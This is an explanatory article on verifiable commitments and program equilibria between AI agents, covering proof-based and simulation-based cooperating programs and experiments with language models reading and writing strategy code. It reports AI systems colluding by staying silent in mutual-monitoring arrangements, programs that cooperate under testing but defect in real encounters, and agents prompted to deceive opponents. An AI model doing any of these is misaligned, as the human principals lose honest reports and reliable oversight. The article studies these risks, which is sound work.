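# Verifiable commitments between AI agents: whether they end collective failure or cause it

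## What a verifiable commitment is and which problem it is meant to solve

A verifiable commitment is a restriction on one's own future action that another party can check before acting. People make rough versions, such as deposits and signed contracts. AI agents, meaning AI systems that act for a person or an organisation (their principal), may be able to make far more exact ones, because one agent can in principle show another the program that will choose its next move. Economists and computer scientists have written about this possibility since the 1980s, and it has become more practical now that AI agents are beginning to deal with one another. The hope is that commitments might get agents out of situations in which each party acts sensibly for itself and both end up worse off.

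### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of such a situation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which AI systems manage two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and, as the example implies, places no value on cleaning the other town's. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, because it values the other's donation as much as its own. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000.

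Subtracting 20,000 from every figure and dividing by 10,000 gives payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how language models behave in such games, uses the same numbers. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

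Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2; against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Switching alone lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0 under mutual defection but raises it from 2 to 3 under mutual cooperation.

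The same logic applies to whole populations. Replicator dynamics is a model in which types that earn more than the average become more common and types that earn less become rarer. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let players meet at random. A cooperator then earns 2x on average, and a defector earns 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. Defectors always earn exactly 1 more, so the share of cooperators shrinks at the rate x(1 − x) and approaches zero. The average payoff, 1 + x, falls too, from 1.5 when half the population cooperates toward 1 as cooperators disappear.

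Language models behave much as the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues tested six of them, all from 2024 or 2025 (one appears twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning), in four one-shot dilemmas of this family and told each to maximise its own points. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated regularly, about half the time in three of the four games. The others almost always defected. On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (universal cooperation), the average payoff was 0.07, and it fell to 0.02 under replicator dynamics as the more cooperative models died out. The instruction matters, because a model that follows it has no reason to cooperate, but an agent that bargains for a principal will often have much the same instruction.

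### From a promise to a commitment

Talking does not help because both players already know everything about the game and have no misunderstanding to clear up, as Dafoe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Saying "I will cooperate" does not change the payoffs. The speaker still earns 1 more by breaking its word, and the listener knows it. People usually solve this problem by interacting repeatedly, so that a player who defects now can be punished later. But some games happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example.

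A commitment is more binding than a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines it as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is either impossible or costly. An army that burns its boats makes its own retreat impossible, while a firm that agrees to a penalty can still break its word if it pays. With the payoffs above, any penalty larger than 1 makes defection the worse choice for the player who faces it. The paper calls a commitment credible when others believe that its maker will follow through. A verifiable commitment is also one that the other party can inspect, so belief in it need not rest on reputation or wishful thinking.

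To solve the dilemma, a commitment must be conditional as well as proven. Suppose the first fund proves that it will give to the climate whatever happens. The second fund then gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so it defects and the first fund gets 0. Suppose instead that the first fund proves that it will give to the climate if the second fund's code does so too, and will otherwise clean streets. The second fund can no longer get 3 by defecting. It now gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

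This second kind is a conditional commitment, one that depends on what the other party does or has committed to. Both the condition and the proof are necessary. If the first fund merely says "I will if you will" and the second believes it, the first can still defect and collect 3. If both funds make conditional commitments, each may also end up waiting for the other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes such commitments as recursive and potentially infinite, and much of the theory of program games is an attempt to stop this regress.

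A unilateral commitment takes effect without the other party's consent, while a legal contract binds only once everyone has signed. Unilateral commitments can be conditional or unconditional. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which individual US states pledge their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, on condition that enough other states do the same. Together, these unilateral pledges amount to a joint agreement. Threats can also be unilateral commitments, since they don't require the victim's consent. Hammond and colleagues observe that ransomware works better if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment.

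Conditional commitments also change how cooperators fare in a population. Let y be the share of players who verifiably cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, and let the rest always defect. A conditional cooperator earns 2 from its own kind and 1 from a defector, or 1 + y on average, while a defector earns 1 from everybody. Cooperators therefore earn y more than defectors and spread, but the first few gain almost nothing. The commitments add a cooperative equilibrium, but a population made up entirely of defectors is still in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises survives when the players submit programs instead of actions, because a program can ignore the code it reads.

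Most of the research concerns three kinds of device. With inspectable code, players exchange programs before play, and each program reads the other before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies this set-up. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by replacing their own. With a payment contract, players agree in advance on transfers between them that depend on what each one does. With escrow, a third party or a program holds money or control until certain conditions are met.

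### Why AI agents might commit more easily than people

People can only partly read one another's intentions from tone of voice, posture and facial expression. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists contracts, treaties and audits among the costlier devices that make up for this. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts leave things unspecified and are expensive to enforce, and that reputation, another common device, works only with accurate monitoring and patient players.

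Software differs from people in ways that affect commitment. Copying it is routine, so an agent may well face a copy or near-copy of itself, for instance when two people use the same product to act for them. Another agent can also read its code or run it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that when an agent's source code is available, others can simulate what it will do before they decide how to treat it. Even when nobody can read the code, it can run many times on different inputs. Hammond and colleagues mention that an AI system could also commit to erasing private information after seeing it, which a human negotiator cannot reliably do.

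Contracting may also become easier. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) contrasts legal contracts, which depend on third-party enforcement, with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that execute automatically when preset conditions are met. If each commitment takes little effort, agents can make many small ones. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this gradual approach to nuclear disarmament, where neither side wants to scrap most of its warheads before the other has begun. Two agents could take turns committing to lines of code that rule out particular moves, each checking the other's last commitment before making its next.

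All of this assumes that whoever reads an agent's code can tell what the agent will do, which is often true of a short program. But today's agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of learned values called weights. Even if a company publishes every weight, the other side cannot tell from them whether the agent will cooperate. According to Levine, even the engineers who design such systems often cannot understand how they reason, except by reading the text they produce along the way. Trial runs help somewhat, but they show only how the network behaves on the inputs tested.

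An agent's owner may alter its code after the other party has inspected it, so that party also needs evidence that the disclosed version is the one now running. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for learning algorithms that assume access to an opponent's parameters. Owners may refuse to expose those parameters for privacy or commercial reasons and ask an intermediary to vouch for them, but the intermediary can take a bribe to misreport. Hammond and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025 and judged that mutual transparency through readable code had yet to find practical applications. One way to avoid having to inspect a network's weights is to have the network write a short program and bind the agent to that program. The network can then remain opaque, provided that it has no further influence on the agent's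 move.

### The people who do not sign

The table lists payoffs only for the players. It leaves out outsiders, meaning anyone whose payoff depends on a commitment but who has no say in its terms. If the two charitable funds bind each other to climate giving, each fund's payoff rises from 1 to 2. Residents of both towns keep their dirty streets, and people elsewhere get slightly less warming. Conitzer and Oesterheld do not use the example to discuss outsiders, but they warn in a footnote that cooperation between AI agents is sometimes unwelcome, since the public generally wants firms to compete on price. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in the table's sense, at their customers' expense.

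Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as the danger in safety arrangements where AI systems challenge or evaluate one another. If each system is individually tempted to report the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means that both keep quiet. The outsiders are then the humans who rely on the reports, quite possibly the agents' own principals.

The table would need a third number in each cell to show the payoff to outsiders. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the two players' combined payoff by 2 units. If payoffs are comparable, as sums of money are, the commitment does good on balance when outsiders gain or when they lose less than 2 units. It does harm on balance when they lose more than 2, even if the device works as intended. The players' eagerness to sign doesn't indicate which is the case, because they gain the same 2 units either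 way. Whether verifiable commitments between AI agents end collective failure or cause it therefore depends as much on the effect on outsiders as on whether the devices work.

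## Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code

Researchers worked out much of the theory of inspectable code long before AI agents could use it. Such code would let the two charitable funds cooperate in a single meeting, without a court to enforce their agreement. But small details of their programs determine whether they cooperate, and the code can enforce very unequal deals as well as equal ones.

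### The program game

Take a game in which player 1 chooses an action a1, player 2 chooses an action a2, and each player i receives a payoff u_i(a1, a2). In the corresponding program game, the players choose programs p1 and p2 instead. Each program takes the other's source code as input and returns an action. Player 1's action is therefore p1(p2), player 2's is p2(p1), and player i's payoff is

U_i(p1, p2) = u_i(p1(p2), p2(p1)).

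The pair (p1, p2) is a program equilibrium if U_1(p1, p2) ≥ U_1(p, p2) for every program p that player 1 could submit, and the same holds for player 2. The rules allow only programs that halt against one another, since a program that runs forever never chooses an action.

In the original game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting leaves the other player's action unchanged. All the new equilibria in the program game arise because the other program reads a player's replacement program and may respond to it.

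In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) trace the idea to the economist Ken Binmore, who in the 1980s imagined players as idealised computers that exchange their code before play. Binmore still considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational. McAfee and Howard each found a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit Howard with introducing the concept in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it in 2004.

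### Exact copies

The program that Howard and McAfee found cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, character for character, and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. To make the comparison, it needs access to its own text, which programmers can arrange with a standard technique called quining.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched can earn at most 1. Switching therefore lowers that player's payoff by at least 1, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while the other program defects.

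This equilibrium breaks very easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, a note that doesn't affect how the code runs, to one program. The two programs would still behave identically towards any third program, but their texts no longer match, so both defect and each player's payoff falls from 2 to 1. If two companies each wrote their own version of CliqueBot, the programs would almost certainly defect against each other.

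A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts, but someone would first have to check that every program on it would cooperate in return. People would do the difficult reasoning, and CliqueBot would only look up the result.

### Proofs

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. The obvious rule is to cooperate if and only if the other program will. When two programs both follow this rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with it, so the rule alone doesn't determine what either program does. Van der Hoek and colleagues searched for such consistent combinations of actions, but Barasz and colleagues object that many games have several of them or none.

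Barasz and colleagues make the rule more definite with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs once each program is assigned a number. If everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will too.

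FairBot's search for a proof could go on forever. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters and so always reaches a decision.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Such a proof would seem to need an endless series of proofs inside it, which can't fit into k characters. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what would happen, and around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

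The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let □C be the statement that a proof of C exists. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if □C, then C" can also prove C. This implication is easy to prove from the code of the two DupocBots, because if a proof of C exists, both searches find it and both programs cooperate. C is therefore provable, so the proof that both programs search for exists.

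The argument behind the theorem has four steps:

1. Let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Logicians know how to write self-referring sentences like this in arithmetic.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can verify that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together with Ψ itself, this yields a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs do cooperate when such a proof exists. It follows that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ asserts, so the reasoning up to this point is a proof of Ψ.
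4. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The self-reference in Ψ replaces the endless series with one finite proof. Mutual defection has no matching argument, because DupocBot never searches for proofs of defection and wouldn't act on one.

This kind of cooperation tolerates differences between programs that would stop CliqueBot from cooperating. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. Cooperation can also tolerate some randomness. Critch and colleagues consider programs that cooperate with probability q once they have proved that the other cooperates with probability at least q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

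Critch and colleagues think human institutions could use the same logic. Suppose two organisations have inspected each other thoroughly, and each has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. They could sign a joint statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would need no enforcement clause, because the organisations' policies would make the prediction come true.

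FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it, but PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

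For its extra test, PrudentBot must show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBot's search will fail. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, because it would have to prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a stronger system. That solution is unavailable when proof length is limited. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version of PrudentBot with such a limit, but whether two copies of it cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.

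Proof-based programs can also be slow, because trying every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the programs can search in any order, so two DupocBots that first try the known proof that they cooperate would finish in a fraction of a second. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) raise a more serious objection in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*: if the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. Without a proof, DupocBot defects, even if the network would have cooperated every time.

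### Why the default matters

Critch and colleagues also study DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program will defect. CupodBot seems the more cooperative of the two, since it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

Yet for large k, two CupodBots defect against each other. The argument is the same as before, with defection in place of cooperation. If a proof of mutual defection exists, both programs find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The two CupodBots, which cooperate by default, therefore earn 1 each, less than the 2 each that two DupocBots earn despite defecting by default.

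A longer search can therefore reduce cooperation. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot will defect is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first change their default, so that they cooperate on evidence of cooperation instead of defecting on evidence of defection.

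They could not determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They considered an argument from symmetry, which assumes that the two programs are mirror images. If so, the programs should take opposite actions, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. But the programs aren't perfect mirror images, because swapping cooperation and defection in them does not swap the two in the proof system.

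Duclaux and colleagues avoided this problem by building a symmetric proof system. It consists of Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that one of the symbols for cooperation and defection stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout any proof gives an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The argument from symmetry then works, so the conjecture holds for every k in this system, though other proof systems may lack the symmetry. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot earns 3 and CupodBot earns 0, although nobody designed DupocBot to exploit anyone. CupodBot cooperates only because its own proof search fails, and DupocBot cannot prove that within its limit.

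They also checked their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but nobody has to trust those agents, because Lean accepts a theorem only if its proof is valid.

Checking has already exposed an error in a published answer. Critch and colleagues set an exercise, marked "easy", about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. They answered that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program once its search is long enough. If the program could prove that it will defect, it could also prove that its cooperation implies the other's defection, because a false premise implies anything. It would then defect, as the first proof predicted, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Among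 the twelve programs in Duclaux and colleagues' main collection, 9 of the 78 pairings remain undecided, because each depends on how long a proof must be to show that another search fails.

### Simulation

A program can also find out what the other will do by running it. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with randomness. Its program cooperates with a small probability e, and otherwise it runs the other program with its own code as the opponent and copies the resulting action.

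When two such programs meet, they start a chain of simulations that ends when one of them cooperates without running another simulation. Each earlier program in the chain copies that cooperation, so both players always cooperate. A chain involves 1/e program runs on average, or 20 if e is 0.05. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

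Whether this is an equilibrium depends on e. Suppose that player 1 submits the simulating program and that player 2 submits a program that cooperates with it with probability q. Player 1's program cooperates outright with probability e and copies cooperation with probability (1 − e)q, so in total it cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. In the running example, player 2 starts from a payoff of 1, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 when player 1 cooperates. Player 2's expected payoff is therefore

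1 − q + 2[e + (1 − e)q] = 1 + 2e + q(1 − 2e).

If e is below one half, player 2's expected payoff rises with q, so player 2 does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If e is above one half, player 2 does best by always defecting, because player 1's program cooperates too often regardless of what it observes. At exactly one half, every q earns 2. A smaller e strengthens the incentive to cooperate but takes more computation. When e is 0.01, a player who always defects earns only 1.02, but two programs that simulate each other need an average of 100 runs per chain.

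The simulating program treats any two programs that behave alike in the same way, so their comments and programming languages don't matter. It can also handle a neural network whose workings nobody understands, as long as it can run the network. But it is slightly exploitable. It earns 1 − e on average against DefectBot, because it sometimes cooperates while DefectBot defects.

Two players may well choose different designs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether such programs are compatible. Löb's theorem suggests that FairBot and the simulating program are. If a proof exists that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The simulating program then does the same, either outright or by copying FairBot's move. The proof's existence would therefore make its conclusion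 true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

The table gives each program's payoff in the running example, assuming that proof searches are long enough. PrudentBot's row is for the version with no limit on proof length.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against its own rewritten version | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
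| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Simulating program | 2 | 2 | 1 − e | 2 |

### Too many equilibria

These designs show that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that a very wide range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives each player at least their minimax payoff. A combination is feasible if the players could produce it by choosing their actions independently, perhaps at random. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold them when they respond as well as possible. Ehud Kalai and colleagues proved a related folk theorem in 2010. Critch and colleagues explain that in this theorem people choose their commitment devices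 at random, while in Tennenholtz's the programs themselves randomise.

The construction generalises CliqueBot. The players agree on any outcome that meets the conditions, and each submits a program that reads the others' programs. If they all match the agreed texts, the program plays its part in the outcome. Otherwise it punishes the player who deviated. Nobody gains by deviating, since a punished player can't earn more than the minimax payoff.

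In the running example the minimax payoff is 1, because a player whose opponent defects can earn 1 by defecting too. Let x and y be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 cooperate. Their payoffs are 1 − x + 2y and 1 − y + 2x. Both payoffs are at least 1 when x ≤ 2y and y ≤ 2x, so the players can sustain any pair of cooperation rates in which neither cooperates more than twice as often as the other.

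Mutual defection, with x and y both 0, satisfies this condition. So does a deal in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates half the time. The payoffs are then (3, 0) half the time and (2, 2) the other half, so player 1 averages 2.5 and player 2 averages 1. In the charity example, the first fund gets 45,000 units and the second gets 30,000, the same as it would have had without any commitment.

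The second fund can't do better by changing only its own program. If it submits anything other than the agreed text, the first fund's program defects and the second fund gets at most 30,000 units. At this extreme, the second fund is indifferent between accepting and refusing the deal, but it would strictly prefer to accept if the first fund defected slightly less often. The reverse deal, which gives 1 to player 1 and 2.5 to player 2, is also an equilibrium. If each player submits a program that insists on its own favourite deal, the texts don't match, so both programs defect and both players earn 1.

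DupocBot and the simulating program offer some protection against lopsided demands. DupocBot won't cooperate with a program that cooperates only half the time, because it can't prove that the program will cooperate. Against the simulating program, a player does best by always cooperating. If one player is certain to submit either program, the other player has no reason to demand more than 2. But if the other player has already submitted a program that demands 2.5, submitting DupocBot earns no more than giving in does. Commitment therefore removes the dilemma but leaves a bargaining problem, in which each player may try to commit first.

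### More than two players

With a third player, each program has two others to simulate, and it simulates both with probability 1 − e. Each simulation therefore leads to 2 − 2e new ones on average. If e is below one half, this average exceeds one, and the number of simulations may grow without end.

A program could avoid this by picking one of the other players at random and simulating only that player. Cooper and colleagues use an example to show why this doesn't always work. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3 units, or defect, which gives 8 units to the defector alone. Player 1 can transfer 3 units from either of them to the other. If everybody cooperates, each player gets 6 units.

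Suppose player 2 defects and player 3 defects in response. Player 2 then gets 8 if player 1 does nothing, which is better than cooperating. If player 1 takes 3 units from player 2, player 2 gets only 5 and regrets defecting. If player 1 punishes player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11. Player 1 must therefore know who defected first. When its program simulates player 2 and finds a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation.

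Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e. This count sets the current round of an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the other programs but gives them the sequence with numbers removed from the start, so they act as if they were in earlier rounds. The simulations always end because they can never go deeper than the original count. They give the program a history of what each program did in each round. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation.

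With shared random numbers, programs of this kind can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can match Tennenholtz's theorem in full. It is still an open question exactly which equilibria remain possible. A similar folk theorem holds even without shared randomness when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in their three-player example and the running prisoner's dilemma.

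*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* covers cases where players need one another's private information before they can cooperate. Its programs make conditional commitments about what to disclose as well as what to do.

### Partial transparency

The programs described so far read each other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied cases where a program receives only an imprecise signal about the other.

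They took eight simple programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, and worked out the result of every pairing. A program scored 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. They then calculated the equilibria and simulated replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations.

When the programs could read one another's code exactly, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. Every fully cooperative equilibrium gave DupocBot a share of at least one ninth, and no other program appeared in all of them. DupocBot keeps defectors out because they earn nothing against it. In a population that is two thirds CooperateBot and one third DupocBot, a defector earns 3 from each encounter with CooperateBot and 0 from each encounter with DupocBot, so it averages 2, the same as everyone else.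 With any less DupocBot in that mix, a defector would earn more than the others.

To model partial transparency, the researchers gave each program a set of probabilities over the eight programs instead of the other program's code. They blurred this signal in two ways. One made programs that behaved alike hard to tell apart, and the other did the same for programs whose code looked alike. The researchers measured transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of the initial uncertainty that the signal removed. Each program had a caution level. At a level of 0.8, for example, it cooperated only if the signal put a probability of at least 0.8 on programs it would cooperate with.

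Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution level of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was possible.

| Caution level | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
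|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Perfect transparency was therefore necessary only if the programs required certainty. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

These results depend on several choices, including how to treat two pairings that involve the unsolved problem about proof length. The researchers assumed the necessary proofs were too long to find. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation with exact code. With blurred signals, however, cooperative equilibria also appeared in separate ranges of low transparency, so there was no longer a single threshold.

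The results also depend on the starting populations. A random mix of eight programs usually contains a fair number of DupocBots, which can cooperate with one another from the beginning. When the researchers added two programs designed to defect specifically against DupocBot or CupodBot, 2.5% of populations failed to reach full cooperation, and most of those were still mutually defecting when the simulation ended. DupocBot had become so rare that it hardly ever met another copy of itself. The experiments also provide little evidence about how players would divide the gains, because none of the eight programs demands an unequal split.

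Duclaux and colleagues prove a general limit on what signals can achieve. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes a different action, the program game has no pure equilibrium outcomes (those in which nobody picks a program at random) beyond those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection, because a player could replace a cooperative program with a defecting one that looks the same, and the other program would go on cooperating.

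Testing a program from outside is unreliable if the program can distinguish a test from the real encounter, since it can then cooperate in the test and defect in the encounter. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem only because its opponent receives the same input in a simulation as in the actual game. That condition may be difficult to guarantee for a neural network with access to other clues about its situation, which is another reason to bind agents to short programs instead.

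## Language models that write and read each other's programs

Binding an agent to a short program achieves little unless the other side can understand the program, and computer programs have been poor at reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The three highest scorers out of 21 entries ignored the code and chose at random. Luck helped them. When a participant reran the same entries 100 times, the top two places went to programs that had defected in most or all of their original matches. Neither set of winners cooperated because of something they had read in an opponent's code.

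Language models can both read ordinary code and write it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests the two abilities separately.

### The reading test

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built a benchmark called SPARC from 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play several rounds. The strategies come from Axelrod, a public Python library, and run from 23 to 278 lines of code. The researchers gave each model one strategy's code and asked whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds if the model did. They found the correct answer by running the program against an opponent that always cooperates.

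Names in a program can reveal its strategy, so a model that sees "Tit for Tat" at the top hardly needs to read the rest. The researchers therefore made two harder versions without changing the programs' logic. For the masked version, they deleted all comments and gave each class (a named block of code) an uninformative label. For the obfuscated version, they also replaced the names of functions, variables and parameters with meaningless strings.

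| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning first | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |

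Flipping a coin would score about 50%. Step-by-step reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini do without prompting, made far more difference than names did. All twelve models in the study date from 2024 or 2025 and have since been superseded, so 88% is better read as a minimum for current models than as an upper limit.

Suppose two agents will cooperate only if each correctly recognises the other's program as cooperative. Even if each does so 88% of the time, both do so only 77% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. Models also did worse on the 85 strategies that use randomness. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, since a program that occasionally defects can go ten rounds without defecting.

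The bigger limitation is that SPARC's question doesn't test whether an agent can recognise a conditional commitment. The answer is "yes" for both tit for tat and a program that always cooperates, because both cooperate with a cooperator, even though only tit for tat punishes defection.

### The playing test

In the second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs that played against each other. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In each round, an agent wrote a plan in plain language and turned it into a Python program, which then played a ten-move game. Both agents saw the results and each other's code before writing new programs for the next round. The researchers did ten runs of ten rounds each.

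One of the games was the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid that always holds one coin of each colour. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. If both players grab whichever coin is nearest, about half the coins each one takes are the other's colour, so on average their gains and losses cancel out.

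The agents had three kinds of instructions. Selfish agents tried to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents had the same goal but sought it as cooperatively as they could, without deceiving or harming the opponent, and defended themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped them, and they were told that the opponent would see their code in later rounds.

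All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited them, but only moderately. Selfish agents were the strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the prisoner's dilemma varied by pairing. Deceptive agents didn't beat their opponents by much in either game.

The researchers had GPT-4o classify how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures against something in the opponent's code, and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only type to use feints (programs designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency. Selfish agents mixed exploitation with defence. After the first round, only 9.9% of responses had no visible connection to the opponent's last program.

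The count of feints measures how often agents meant to mislead, which may be more often than they would have fooled anyone. This is because GPT-4o could read each agent's private plan, which the opponent never saw, and deceptive agents had instructions to describe any deception there.

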